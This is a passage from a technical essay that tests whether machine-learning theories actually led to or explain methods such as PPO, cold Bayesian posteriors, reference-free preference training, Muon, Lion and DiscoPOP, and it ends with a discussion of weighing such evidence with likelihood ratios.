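To run the test, the evaluator finds a prescription, which is something definite that the theory tells users to do, and an ablation in which ignoring it gave better results. The evaluator then looks at what the next release does, in its default settings, its code and its technical report. Developers usually respond in one of three ways:

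1. They keep the prescription, because they doubt the ablation or accept the loss.
2. They revise one of the theory's assumptions and test the revision.
3. They drop the prescription but go on citing the theory.

Revising an assumption is ordinary science if the revised theory makes a prediction that could fail. Dropping a prescription looks worse for the theory, but the theory may not be at fault. Following it may take too much computation. An assumption may be false in this application, so the theory never applied. The developers may have a different goal. The ablation may also be poor, often because one version had better-tuned settings than the other. The evaluator can sometimes check these explanations by testing whether the prescription works when there is enough computation, the assumption holds, the developers return to the original goal, or both versions get equal tuning.

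### From TRPO to PPO

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), became the usual algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO was developed from PPO.

Both algorithms deal with the same difficulty. An agent learns from situations that its current policy got it into, but a changed policy will get into different ones. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a limit on the resulting error. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state. $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$ estimates the new policy's total reward from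 the advantages in the states that the old policy visits. Then

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage. If the policy doesn't change, the two sides are equal. An update that maximizes the right-hand side therefore never lowers the total reward.

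This theory leaves almost nothing open, since it prescribes a penalty, the quantity to penalize and the coefficient, $C$. But when $\gamma$ is 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$. Suppose every state offers the same two actions, with advantages of 1 and −1, and the policy picks each half the time. The update that maximizes the bound raises the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.5013, while TRPO as released would raise it to 0.57.

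| The theory's prescription | What replaced it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty with coefficient $C$ | A fixed limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence (TRPO) | $C$ makes the steps tiny, and a smaller penalty is hard to choose |
| The largest KL divergence in any state | The average over states (TRPO) | One constraint for every state is impractical |
| Any direct control of KL divergence | Clipping (PPO) | Simpler code and better scores |

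Schulman and colleagues acknowledge the first two departures and add that their theory ignores errors in the estimated advantages. They also tested both departures. They tuned the step size of an older method with a fixed penalty coefficient, but it never got two of the simulated robots, a hopper and a walker, to move forward. TRPO with $\delta$ = 0.01 succeeded on both robots.

There is less evidence on averaging. An average divergence of 0.01 over 1,000 equally common states permits a divergence of 10 in one of them, so limiting the average could in principle allow a disastrous change in a rare state. The researchers found it practical to control the maximum only on one easy task, balancing a pole on a cart, where learning was somewhat slower than when they controlled the average. The computation required was therefore a real reason to depart from the theory, but following the theory brought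 no benefit on that task.

Two years later, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) described the average-KL limit as heuristic until then and supplied a bound that uses the average. This bound justifies the form of the constraint but not the step sizes used in practice. In the two-action example with $\delta$ = 0.01, it guarantees only that the total reward won't fall by more than about 197, but even the worst possible policy would lower it by just 100.

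#### Clipping

PPO gave up the constraint as well. Let $r$ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and $A$ the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A\big),$$

where clipping replaces any $r$ outside the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$ with the nearest end of the range. With $c$ = 0.2, an action with an advantage of 2 contributes 2.4 once its probability has risen by 20%, and no more than that however far it rises.

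In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the theory behind TRPO suggests a penalty. They compared a penalty with alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, using three random seeds for each and scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

| Version | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, adjusted during training | 0.74 |
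| KL penalty, fixed | 0.72 |
| Neither | −0.39 |

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* recommends clipping and keeps trust regions as the motivation. Its experiment tested fixed penalty coefficients from 0.3 to 10, but not the coefficient the theory prescribes. PPO averages over time steps, while the theory's bound sums over them, so in PPO's units the prescribed coefficient is 396 times the largest advantage.

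Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability further once it reaches the limit, but it does not keep the policy within a trust region. Updates for other actions can still carry the probability past the limit, and nothing pulls it back. Even a ratio inside the limits does not cap the KL divergence. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the new one gives them 0.5, almost 0 and almost 0.5. The ratio for the first action is exactly 1, but the KL divergence grows without bound as the second action's probability approaches 0. *Mirror Learning* (2022) concludes that PPO violates the core principles of trust-region learning. But it also offers a different theory that covers PPO, and, as with the average-KL limit, this theory came after the practice. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) cites it as guaranteeing steady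 improvement and convergence for the clipped objective.

#### What the ablations found

The standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and starting from special initial weights. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) separated the effects of these additions from those of the algorithms. The figures below are average rewards on three simulated bodies, with at least 80 agents trained for each figure.

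| Algorithm | Additions | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Standard set | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | None | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | None | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Best set found | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without clipping | Best set found | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

PPO and TRPO earned similar rewards on the walker and hopper without the code additions, and TRPO beat PPO on the humanoid when both used them. On every task, the additions changed the reward more than the choice of algorithm did, which means that much of PPO's advantage over TRPO had come from code that neither theory covers.

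The last row seems to contradict the 2017 experiment, in which PPO without clipping did worse than random. Tuning probably explains much of the difference. The 2017 comparison held the learning rate fixed, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best one, and the best rate without clipping was five to eight times smaller than the best rate with it. They also searched over combinations of additions for the unclipped version, which gave it an advantage over ordinary PPO, which had to use the standard set. Unclipped PPO still did clearly worse on the walker.

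Small learning rates can also keep successive policies close together. Engstrom's group measured this closeness directly and found that tuned PPO kept the average KL divergence low, with or without the additions, even though its probability ratios repeatedly broke the clipping limit. These results are compatible with the general idea behind trust regions, but they count against the claim that clipping is what keeps the policies close.

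Later developers mostly kept clipping anyway. GRPO inherited it, and DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probability of unlikely tokens could rise faster. The original theory never called for clipping, so developers who kept it were following a habit that works rather than the theory.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, took the theory more seriously and tested a revision. They replaced KL divergence with total variation distance, which is half the average of $|r-1|$, and replaced clipping with

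$$rA - \frac{|A|}{2c}(r-1)^2.$$

This expression peaks when $r$ reaches the limit and falls beyond it, so every data point pulls its ratio back toward the limit. With three-layer policy networks, PPO and the new method each won three of six robot tasks. With seven layers, the new method won all six. PPO's average deviation from a ratio of 1 exceeded 100 at some point on each of those tasks, while the new method's stayed below 0.2. Controlling the ratio thus seems to matter most when PPO fails to control it at all. However, Xie and colleagues did not retune the settings for the deeper networks, and a smaller learning rate might have solved PPO's problem there.

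### Cold posteriors

Bayes' rule makes a stricter prescription than the trust-region bound, because it contains no constant that a user could loosen. An ordinary neural network uses one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many sets, and weights each by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives the training data. Researchers often raise the posterior to a power:

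$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of weights, $D$ the data and $T$ the temperature. Under Bayes' rule, $T = 1$. A temperature below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which acts as though each training example had occurred $1/T$ times. If one set of weights is three times as probable as another at $T = 1$, it is about 59,000 times as probable at $T = 0.1$.

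Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested the prescription on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They sampled sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. At $T$ = 1 both Bayesian networks did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. The image classifier improved markedly below $T$ = 0.1 and was still better than the ordinary network at 0.0001. The review classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

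Other researchers had already departed from Bayes' rule, sometimes without noticing, while presenting their methods as Bayesian. Wenzel and colleagues list eight earlier papers that used cold posteriors or an equivalent adjustment, and they knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at temperature $T$ = 1. In two of the eight papers, the adjustment began as a programming mistake.

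Wenzel's group then tried to find which assumption had failed. To check for sampling errors, they ran their sampler on small networks with artificial data, where $T$ = 1 had to be best, and the results agreed. Changing the batch size or the variance of the prior did not remove the effect. The prior did look poor, though, because networks drawn from it tended to assign nearly every image to the same few classes. A test of whether common training tricks had corrupted the likelihood was slightly inconclusive.

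#### Data augmentation

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) examined the training tricks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. Image classifiers are usually trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture, which is called data augmentation. The team used the code from the 2020 paper to test networks with and without augmentation, and with two ways of normalizing the signals inside the network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

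| Augmentation | Normalization | $T$ = 1 | $T$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Batch | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| On | Filter response | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Off | Batch | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Off | Filter response | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Turning augmentation off reversed the effect, probably because augmented copies break the assumption behind the likelihood. Reviewing this work in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) explain that naive augmentation undercounts the training data, and a cold posterior compensates by giving the data more weight.

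Izmailov's group also ran a far more exact sampler on 512 specialized processors. For CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training. Without augmentation, the Bayesian networks at $T$ = 1 beat both ordinary networks and ensembles of 50 ordinary networks. On the film reviews, $T$ = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried.

This is a good example of revising an assumption and testing the revision, because the effect could have persisted after the assumption was restored. But the most accurate entry in the table is still a cold posterior with augmentation, so a developer who wants the best classifier has a reason to ignore the theory's prescription even after learning why it fails. Izmailov and colleagues also found that their Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary networks on corrupted images, and that lowering the temperature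 closed the gap in a small test on handwritten digits.

#### Where the dispute stands

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that accounting for augmentation does not entirely remove the cold posterior effect in some models. Marek and colleagues describe one group that built a principled form of augmentation and still found that cold posteriors did better. They describe another that found a stronger effect on smaller datasets, which suggests that the prior contributes to it. Another proposed cause is the way people build benchmarks. If a dataset keeps only images on which several labelers agreed, each label is stronger evidence than one person's opinion, and a cold posterior is the right response.

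Marek and colleagues conclude that the effect has several causes, all of which seem to make the network underfit, or treat clean labels as noisier than they are. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) also interprets the effect as a sign of underfitting. It argues that a cold posterior is a proper Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood, both of which depend on $T$. Wenzel's group had rejected an earlier argument of this kind. One difficulty is that the probabilities from a cooled likelihood no longer add up to 1. If a classifier gives two classes 0.5 each, at $T$ = 0.1 each becomes about 0.001.

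If the argument succeeds and every temperature is the right one for some prior and likelihood, users can no longer rely on Bayes' rule to choose a temperature. Marek's group avoided this problem by keeping $T$ = 1 and changing only the prior, to one that favors confident predictions. The result nearly matched a cold posterior. This shows that keeping $T$ = 1 can work, but because the researchers designed the prior to reproduce the effect of cooling, the result supports the theory less than it would have with a prior chosen for independent reasons.

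Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, add a cause that involves no error in the prior, the likelihood or the data. Exact posteriors usually take too much computation, so many people use an approximation that treats the weights as independent. Suppose a linear model has two inputs that are always equal in the training data, with prior variance 1 and enough data to add 10 to the precision (1 divided by the variance) of each weight taken alone. For a new input of (1, 1), the exact posterior gives a predictive variance of 2/21, or 0.095, while the approximation gives 2/11, or 0.18. Cooling the approximation to $T$ = 0.52 makes the two variances equal. For an input of (1, −1), which is unlike the training data, the approximation is far too confident, so a warm posterior is better. Odgers and colleagues do not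 dispute the other causes.

Dataset size also matters. According to *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), tempering the likelihood can change predictions in small samples but has no meaningful effect in moderate to large ones, once the posterior has begun to concentrate. Reinforcement learning starts with little data, and *Priors Matter* (2025) reports a clear correlation there between lower temperatures and better play in simple video games. Six years after the first systematic test, researchers have several partial explanations but no general rule for which temperature a given network needs.

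### Training without the reference model

The KL-regularized objective of RLHF includes a reference model and a penalty when the policy diverges from it. Since 2024, a growing number of developers have left out one or both.

SimPO, which Yu Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a version of DPO without a reference model. It replaces each completion's log-ratio with the average log-probability of its tokens, and requires a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected completions. In the DPO derivation, removing the reference model is equivalent to using one that gives every completion equal probability, so the penalty for departing from the reference would push the policy toward random text rather than the original model. The derivation no longer holds once the log-probability is averaged over tokens. Meng's group reported win rates up to 6.4 percentage points above DPO's on AlpacaEval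 2. They gave practical reasons for the design, namely that it saves memory and that the average log-probability is closer to what guides generation. They credited a small learning rate and varied data, among other things, with preventing harmful drift.

Not all later releases dropped the reference model as SimPO does. Tülu 3's developers tried SimPO, among other methods, before settling on length-normalized DPO, which keeps the reference model. Olmo 3 (2025) and Limite 1B (2026) also kept it. SimPO's better scores on one set of benchmarks evidently did not carry over to every training recipe. These developers were not strongly attached to DPO's derivation either, since length normalization departs from it.

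Practitioners in reinforcement learning have departed further from the theory. DAPO removed the KL penalty entirely, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its 32-billion-parameter model solved 50% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, up from 30% with the GRPO baseline. But the published ablation adds other changes one at a time and doesn't separately test removing the penalty, so the improvement can't be attributed to the removal.

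In its V3.2 report, DeepSeek found that the best strength of KL penalty varies by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. DeepSeek also corrected the gradient of the KL estimator, so it made the penalty fit the theory while turning it off where it didn't help. This is hard to describe as ignoring the theory, because the derivation allows any positive $\beta$.

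A changed goal explains much of this. Ziegler's group wanted the penalty partly to keep the policy where a learned reward model was valid, and a program that checks a mathematical answer has far fewer errors to exploit. The formula for the best policy also shows that the penalty has little influence on accuracy in this setting. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The always-correct policy with the lowest KL divergence from the reference model keeps that model's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its divergence is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. With $\beta$ = 0.04, the value in DeepSeek's first paper on GRPO, the penalty is about 0.06, while the average reward rises by 0.8.

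The KL penalty still affects which correct answers a policy produces. Without it, a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that keeps the original variety. Korbak and colleagues wanted the penalty for exactly this reason, so if removing it in mathematics left variety intact, that would count against their explanation. Accuracy on the first attempt doesn't measure variety. A better test would compare how often models trained with and without the penalty solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and how many different solutions they find.

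If the changed-goal reading is right, the same developers should keep the reference model where the old goal still applies. Olmo 3's developers did so, using a reference model when training on preferences but leaving out the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Practice in 2026 remains divided. *What Broke & Why* advises users to move the penalty into the reward rather than delete it. Some of the earlier ablations may also have tested a faulty version of the penalty instead of the one the theory prescribes, since Yao and colleagues' corrected version sometimes did much better.

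### Muon's output layer

Muon's designers departed from their theory in one place, a language model's output layer, which turns the network's final signals into a score for every token. The layer is an ordinary weight matrix, so steepest descent under the spectral norm appears to prescribe orthogonalized updates for it, as for the hidden layers. They train it with AdamW instead. Keller Jordan reports in his write-up that AdamW worked better and that this does not seem to follow from the theory.

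Extra computation is an unlikely reason. Newton–Schulz's computation per weight depends mainly on the matrix's shorter side, which is 768 for both the output layer and the hidden layers in a small GPT-2 model. The goal did not change either, since the contest always rewarded reaching a low loss quickly. The ablation used small models and short runs, so it may be a poor guide to large models.

A failed assumption is a more plausible explanation. The spectral norm measures a change in a layer's output by its Euclidean length. For scores that feed directly into token probabilities, the largest change to any single score may matter more, and a norm based on that would lead to a different update. Anyone could propose this revision after seeing the result, so it needs to make a new prediction that can be tested. For example, it might imply that Muon's disadvantage on the output layer should shrink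 as the number of possible outputs falls. An experimenter could test this by training classifiers with 10, 1,000 and 50,000 classes and tuning both optimizers for each.

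## How reliable the tests are, and how to combine them

One way to check the six tests is to run them on methods whose origin nobody disputes, such as those found by automated search. A search program tries thousands of variations and keeps the ones that score best, with no theory of why they work, so a theorem that explains the winning method did not lead to it. If such a theorem passes a test, passing that test is weak evidence that a theory led to its method.

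### Lion and its weight limit

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used evolutionary search at Google to find an optimizer they named Lion. The search began with AdamW, written as a short program, and changed it at random by inserting a statement, deleting one or altering an argument. It made more variants of the programs that scored well. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs and ran about a tenth of them on small training tasks.

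The winning program was untidy. It clipped the gradient, took the arcsine of the result, and computed a hyperbolic cosine that had no effect. The Google team deleted these steps by hand after finding that quality did not drop without them. What remained was

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

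where $g$ is the gradient, $m$ the momentum, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount, $\eta$, up or down. On ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, one image classifier reached 77.4% accuracy with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW.

Eight months later a group at the University of Texas at Austin supplied a theory. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, proved that the weight decay $\lambda$ confines each weight to at most $1/\lambda$ in size. The sign term can push a weight outward by at most $\eta$, while decay pulls it back by $\eta\lambda$ times its size. At a size of $1/\lambda$ the two are equal. As long as $\eta\lambda$ is below 1,

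$$|w_t| - \frac{1}{\lambda} \;\le\; (1-\eta\lambda)\left(|w_{t-1}| - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right),$$

so a weight that starts inside the limit stays there, and one that starts outside loses at least a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its excess at every step.

The harder part was to show that, within this limit, Lion minimizes the loss. The loss can rise and fall along the way, so the proof needed another quantity that only falls. For weights inside the limit, it is

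$$H = f(w) + c\sum_i \big(|m_i| + \lambda w_i m_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the loss and $c$ a positive constant. No term in the sum is negative. A term is zero if the momentum for that weight is zero, or if the weight is already at the limit and the loss would fall only by pushing it further out. The Texas team found $H$ by "working backwards with some guesswork".

They illustrated the theory with the function $(w_1 - 1.5)^2 + w_2^2$, which is lowest at $w_1 = 1.5$. With $\lambda$ = 0.5 the limit is 2, and Lion reached the minimum. With $\lambda$ = 1.5 the limit is 0.67, and Lion stopped there. An ordinary penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared weights would pull $w_1$ down to 1.2 even at $\lambda$ = 0.5. The theory therefore makes the distinctive prediction that raising $\lambda$ should not increase the final loss until the limit excludes the minimum. For this function the threshold is $\lambda$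 = 0.67, and the loss started to rise at about 0.6. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the training loss started to rise at about 0.56.

The limit itself held in every network the Texas team checked. With $\lambda$ = 10, all the weights of an image classifier were within 0.1 after about 200 steps.

### Running the six tests on Lion

| Test | Result for Lion's theory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The theory came eight months after the optimizer | Fails |
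| Same algorithm | The limit holds for the real code, but the convergence proof assumes exact gradients and a smooth loss | Mostly passes |
| Hyperparameters | $\lambda$ has an exact meaning, but the theory gives no value that users can compute in advance | Partly passes |
| Predicted failures | The threshold in $\lambda$ appeared, but the theory does not cover Lion's known weak points | Partly passes |
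| Removal | Nobody has done a controlled experiment, and indirect evidence is unfavorable | Doubtful |
| Practice | There is no clear conflict between the theory and an experiment | Not testable |

Only the dates show that the theory is a retrofit. Without them, an evaluator would see a theorem that closely matches the code, gives a hyperparameter a meaning and yields a successful prediction, and might reasonably guess that someone had derived Lion from it.

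The theory matches the code closely partly because the Google team had already simplified the program by hand, before anyone offered a theory, into a form that suited one. The limit would also apply to the program before the cleanup, because its steps were bounded too. But that program used a distorted gradient, so the rest of the proof wouldn't apply as written.

The theory implies that the ideal $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the largest weight in the solution that training would reach without a limit on weight size. Nobody knows that weight in advance. The convergence proof also requires $\beta_2$ to be larger than $\beta_1$ but doesn't determine how much larger. The search produced $\beta_2 = 0.99$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$. When the Google team trained the same ImageNet classifier as before, now with strong data augmentation, using a single value for both lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 79.5% or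 79.9%, depending on the value. Both results were below AdamW's 80.1%.

The threshold in $\lambda$ is good evidence that the theory describes Lion's behavior. It is weaker as a prediction, because the threshold and the experimental result appear in the same paper, so an outsider can't tell which came first. The theory also doesn't explain the Google team's earlier findings that Lion probably has no advantage over AdamW with batches smaller than 64 and that its advantage shrinks on very large, high-quality datasets.

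The removal test checks whether the limit is the reason for Lion's success. Some evidence comes from a language model with 7.5 billion parameters that the Google team trained with $\lambda$ = 0.01, which made the limit 100. The run took about 100,000 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.0001, so no weight could have moved by more than 10. The limit therefore had no effect, yet Lion still did slightly better than the optimizer Adafactor on average across several benchmarks. For an image classifier with $\lambda$ = 10, however, the limit was 0.1, which training could easily reach.

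A proper experiment would test the limit and the decay separately, since $\lambda$ controls both. Lion could be run without decay, but with every weight clamped to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. If this version matched ordinary Lion, the limit would explain Lion's performance. Clamping AdamW's weights to the same range would show whether the limit accounts for the difference between the two optimizers.

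The Texas team were surprised that a random search had produced an algorithm with such a rich theory, and wondered whether the design of the search space was responsible, which seems likely. The limit requires only steps of bounded size and decay applied separately from the gradient, and the search began with a program that already applied decay this way. The versions of Lion with a single momentum constant obey the same limit, but they did worse than AdamW. A theorem that covers both good and bad optimizers is easy to find for whichever one a search selects.

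### The same limit for Muon

The Texas team's theory covers a family of optimizers that replace Lion's sign function with other functions derived from a convex function. In 2025 two members of the team and a coauthor used it to analyze Muon with weight decay. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* proves that the spectral norm of each weight matrix ends up at or below $1/\lambda$, for almost the same reason as with Lion. An exactly orthogonalized step has a spectral norm of 1 before multiplication by the learning rate, so when a weight matrix's norm is $1/\lambda$, the decay shrinks it by as much as the step can add.

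With $\lambda$ = 2, the singular values of an image classifier's weight matrices all fell below 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. Larger image classifiers and language models of 100 million and 300 million parameters also met the $1/\lambda$ limit, at $\lambda$ = 2 and at $\lambda$ = 4. The exact limit depends on the code. If approximate orthogonalization leaves a singular value of 1.2, the guaranteed limit is $1.2/\lambda$, and any extra scaling of the update changes the limit in proportion.

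The paper, published in a journal in 2026, also proves that Muon approaches a solution of the constrained problem. With noisy gradients, however, the guarantee includes an error term that shrinks only with larger batches, not with longer training.

The limit can't explain Muon's first speed records, because Keller Jordan's original update had no weight decay, and there is no limit when $\lambda$ = 0. The limit might explain part of the improvement from adding weight decay later, but the published experiments confirm that it holds and don't test whether it helps.

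Muon also shows how dates can mislead. The general theory appeared in October 2023, a year before Muon, and *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King*, a short note on the connection, derives the limit directly from it. Someone who compared only those dates might think the theory had led to Muon, but Jordan credits other work in his records, and the 2025 paper presents the connection as new. Still, the theory deserves credit for correctly describing Muon after being developed for a different optimizer.

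### A preference loss proposed by GPT-4

Search is a less reliable source of theory-free methods when a language model does the searching. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write replacements for the DPO loss. They trained a model with each proposal, scored it on a chatbot benchmark called MT-Bench, and gave GPT-4 the score before asking for the next one. After about 100 proposals they picked out a loss that they named DiscoPOP:

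$$f(z) = \big(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\big)\log\big(1+e^{-z}\big) + \sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z}.$$

Here $z$ is $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios in DPO, and $\tau$ is 0.05. The first part is the DPO loss and the second is an exponential loss. The weight shifts toward the exponential loss as the model comes to favor the preferred answer.

DiscoPOP, like Muon, has a mixed origin. Theory may have influenced GPT-4's proposals, because GPT-4 was trained on much of the machine learning literature and the prompt included established losses. Theory certainly influenced the search space. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that GPT-4 replaced only the outer function in DPO, within a framework that other researchers had built. The log-ratios inside that function still come from the original derivation.

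| Loss | MT-Bench (used in the search) | Win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate against human-preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.89 | 11.2% | 88.3% |
| Best scorer in the search | 7.98 | 10.7% | 84.7% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 13.2% | 87.6% |
| Fixed half-and-half mixture | 7.93 | 10.3% | 86.3% |

The win rates have standard errors of about one percentage point. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP partly because it did well on the tasks in the last two columns, so those scores probably overstate its performance a little.

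At the start of training, $z$ is 0. The DPO loss slopes downward there (−0.5), so training favors the preferred answer. But the DiscoPOP loss slopes upward there (about 0.78) from a dip near $z$ = −0.12, so a small step makes the preferred answer *less* likely relative to the rejected one. Lu and colleagues suggest that this irregular part of the loss might help by introducing a curriculum or some randomness.

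Nobody proposed this explanation before the search, and the evidence for it is thin. The fixed mixture in the table has no dip and did worse than DiscoPOP on both held-out tasks, which mildly supports the explanation. But the mixture also applies the exponential loss to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so the missing dip may not be the reason it did worse. The dip seems to explain one failure. When Lu's group trained a model to write positive film reviews with $\beta$ = 0.01, it wrote mostly negative ones, and they suspect that training got stuck in the dip.

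*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) offers another explanation made after a search. An evolved optimizer used a warmup but omitted Adam's bias correction, which compensates for running averages that start at zero. The paper suggests that the two do similar jobs, so one makes the other redundant. A simpler possibility is that the evolved optimizer may have had little to correct. With Adam's default constants, omitting the correction makes the first step 3.2 times too large, so a warmup would help. With the evolved constants, 0.855 and 0.936, an Adam-style first step would be only 0.57 of its proper size, and later steps would never be more than about 15% too large. Adding the correction back, with and without the warmup, would test both ideas.

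### Which test bears on which question

Lion's theory was not the origin of the method, has not been shown to explain why it works, and gives a little guidance. A single score would hide these differences, so the evaluator should keep separate tallies for origin, explanation and guidance. The table shows how much each test can contribute to each tally.

| Test | Origin | Explanation | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
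| Dates and causal path | Strong | Disputed | None |
| Same algorithm, with a repair experiment | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hyperparameters | Weak | Weak, unless the theory supplied a value before anyone searched | Strong |
| Predicted failures | Weak | Strong, if the prediction came first | Strong |
| Removal experiment | None | Strong | Weak |
| Practice | Weak | Weak | Strong |

The removal experiment contributes nothing on origin because a false theory can lead to a good method.

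### Combining results with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a test result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. To combine several results, the evaluator starts with the odds before testing and multiplies them by the ratio for each result:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times R_1 \times R_2 \times R_3.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. An evaluator starts with even odds that a new optimizer works for the reason given in its theorem. The theorem predicts that training will fail with very large batches, and it does. The evaluator thinks this result had a 60% chance if the explanation is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The theorem also predicts that the best learning rate will stop rising at about the same batch size, which it does, for a ratio of 2. Then a removal experiment destroys the property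 that is supposed to produce the benefit, but the benefit survives. The evaluator thinks this result had a 20% chance if the explanation is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong, for a ratio of 1/4. The final odds are 3 × 2 × 1/4, or 1.5 to 1 in favor of the explanation.

Suppose that the first two results came from the same set of training runs, and that any optimizer that fails with large batches also shows the change in learning rate. The second result then adds no evidence, so the two together count as a single factor of 3. The odds fall to 0.75 to 1, which reverses the conclusion.

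Each ratio must take the earlier results as given. For the second result, the ratio is how much more probable that result is under the explanation, given that training failed with large batches. In this example, the verdict stays favorable only if that ratio is above 4/3. Real evidence often overlaps in this way. Several of the removal experiments on Muon used small language models based on the NanoGPT contest. A quirk of that set-up could have affected all of them, so they should count for less than the same number of unrelated experiments.

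Some impressive results have a ratio of 1. For example, Lion's weights stayed within $1/\lambda$ in every network that the Texas team checked, which the algebra guarantees whether or not the limit is why Lion works. These checks confirm that the theorem applies to the code, but no number of them would change the odds that the limit explains Lion's success.

The ratios are hard to choose. The best source would be a list of methods with known origins and the share of each kind that passes each test, but very few such methods exist. This limits how much any test can show about origin. For example, Lion's retrofitted theory mostly passes the comparison with the running code. Counting that as one pass in one case, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next retrofitted theory a 2/3 chance of passing. Even if every theory that led to its method passed, the ratio would be only 1.5.

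### Whether it matters that a theory came late

Philosophers of science have long debated whether evidence supports a theory less if the theory's author knew the evidence beforehand. A theory accommodates an observation if its author used that observation to build it, and predicts the observation otherwise. A thought experiment in *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, suggests that the difference matters. A scientist who falsely claims to have predicted a result seems to be pretending to have stronger evidence than she has, but her lie would be harmless if prediction counted for no more than accommodation.

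Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the real problem with accommodation, which means building a theory to fit known data, is overfitting. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point in a set of noisy measurements, but it will predict new points badly because it has fitted the noise. A scientist who already has the data may fit a theory to the noise in the same way. Someone who predicts data they haven't seen can't fit its noise, so a successful prediction suggests that they balanced simplicity and fit sensibly. Hitchcock and Sober propose that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting. Critics doubt that a successful prediction is good evidence of this balance.

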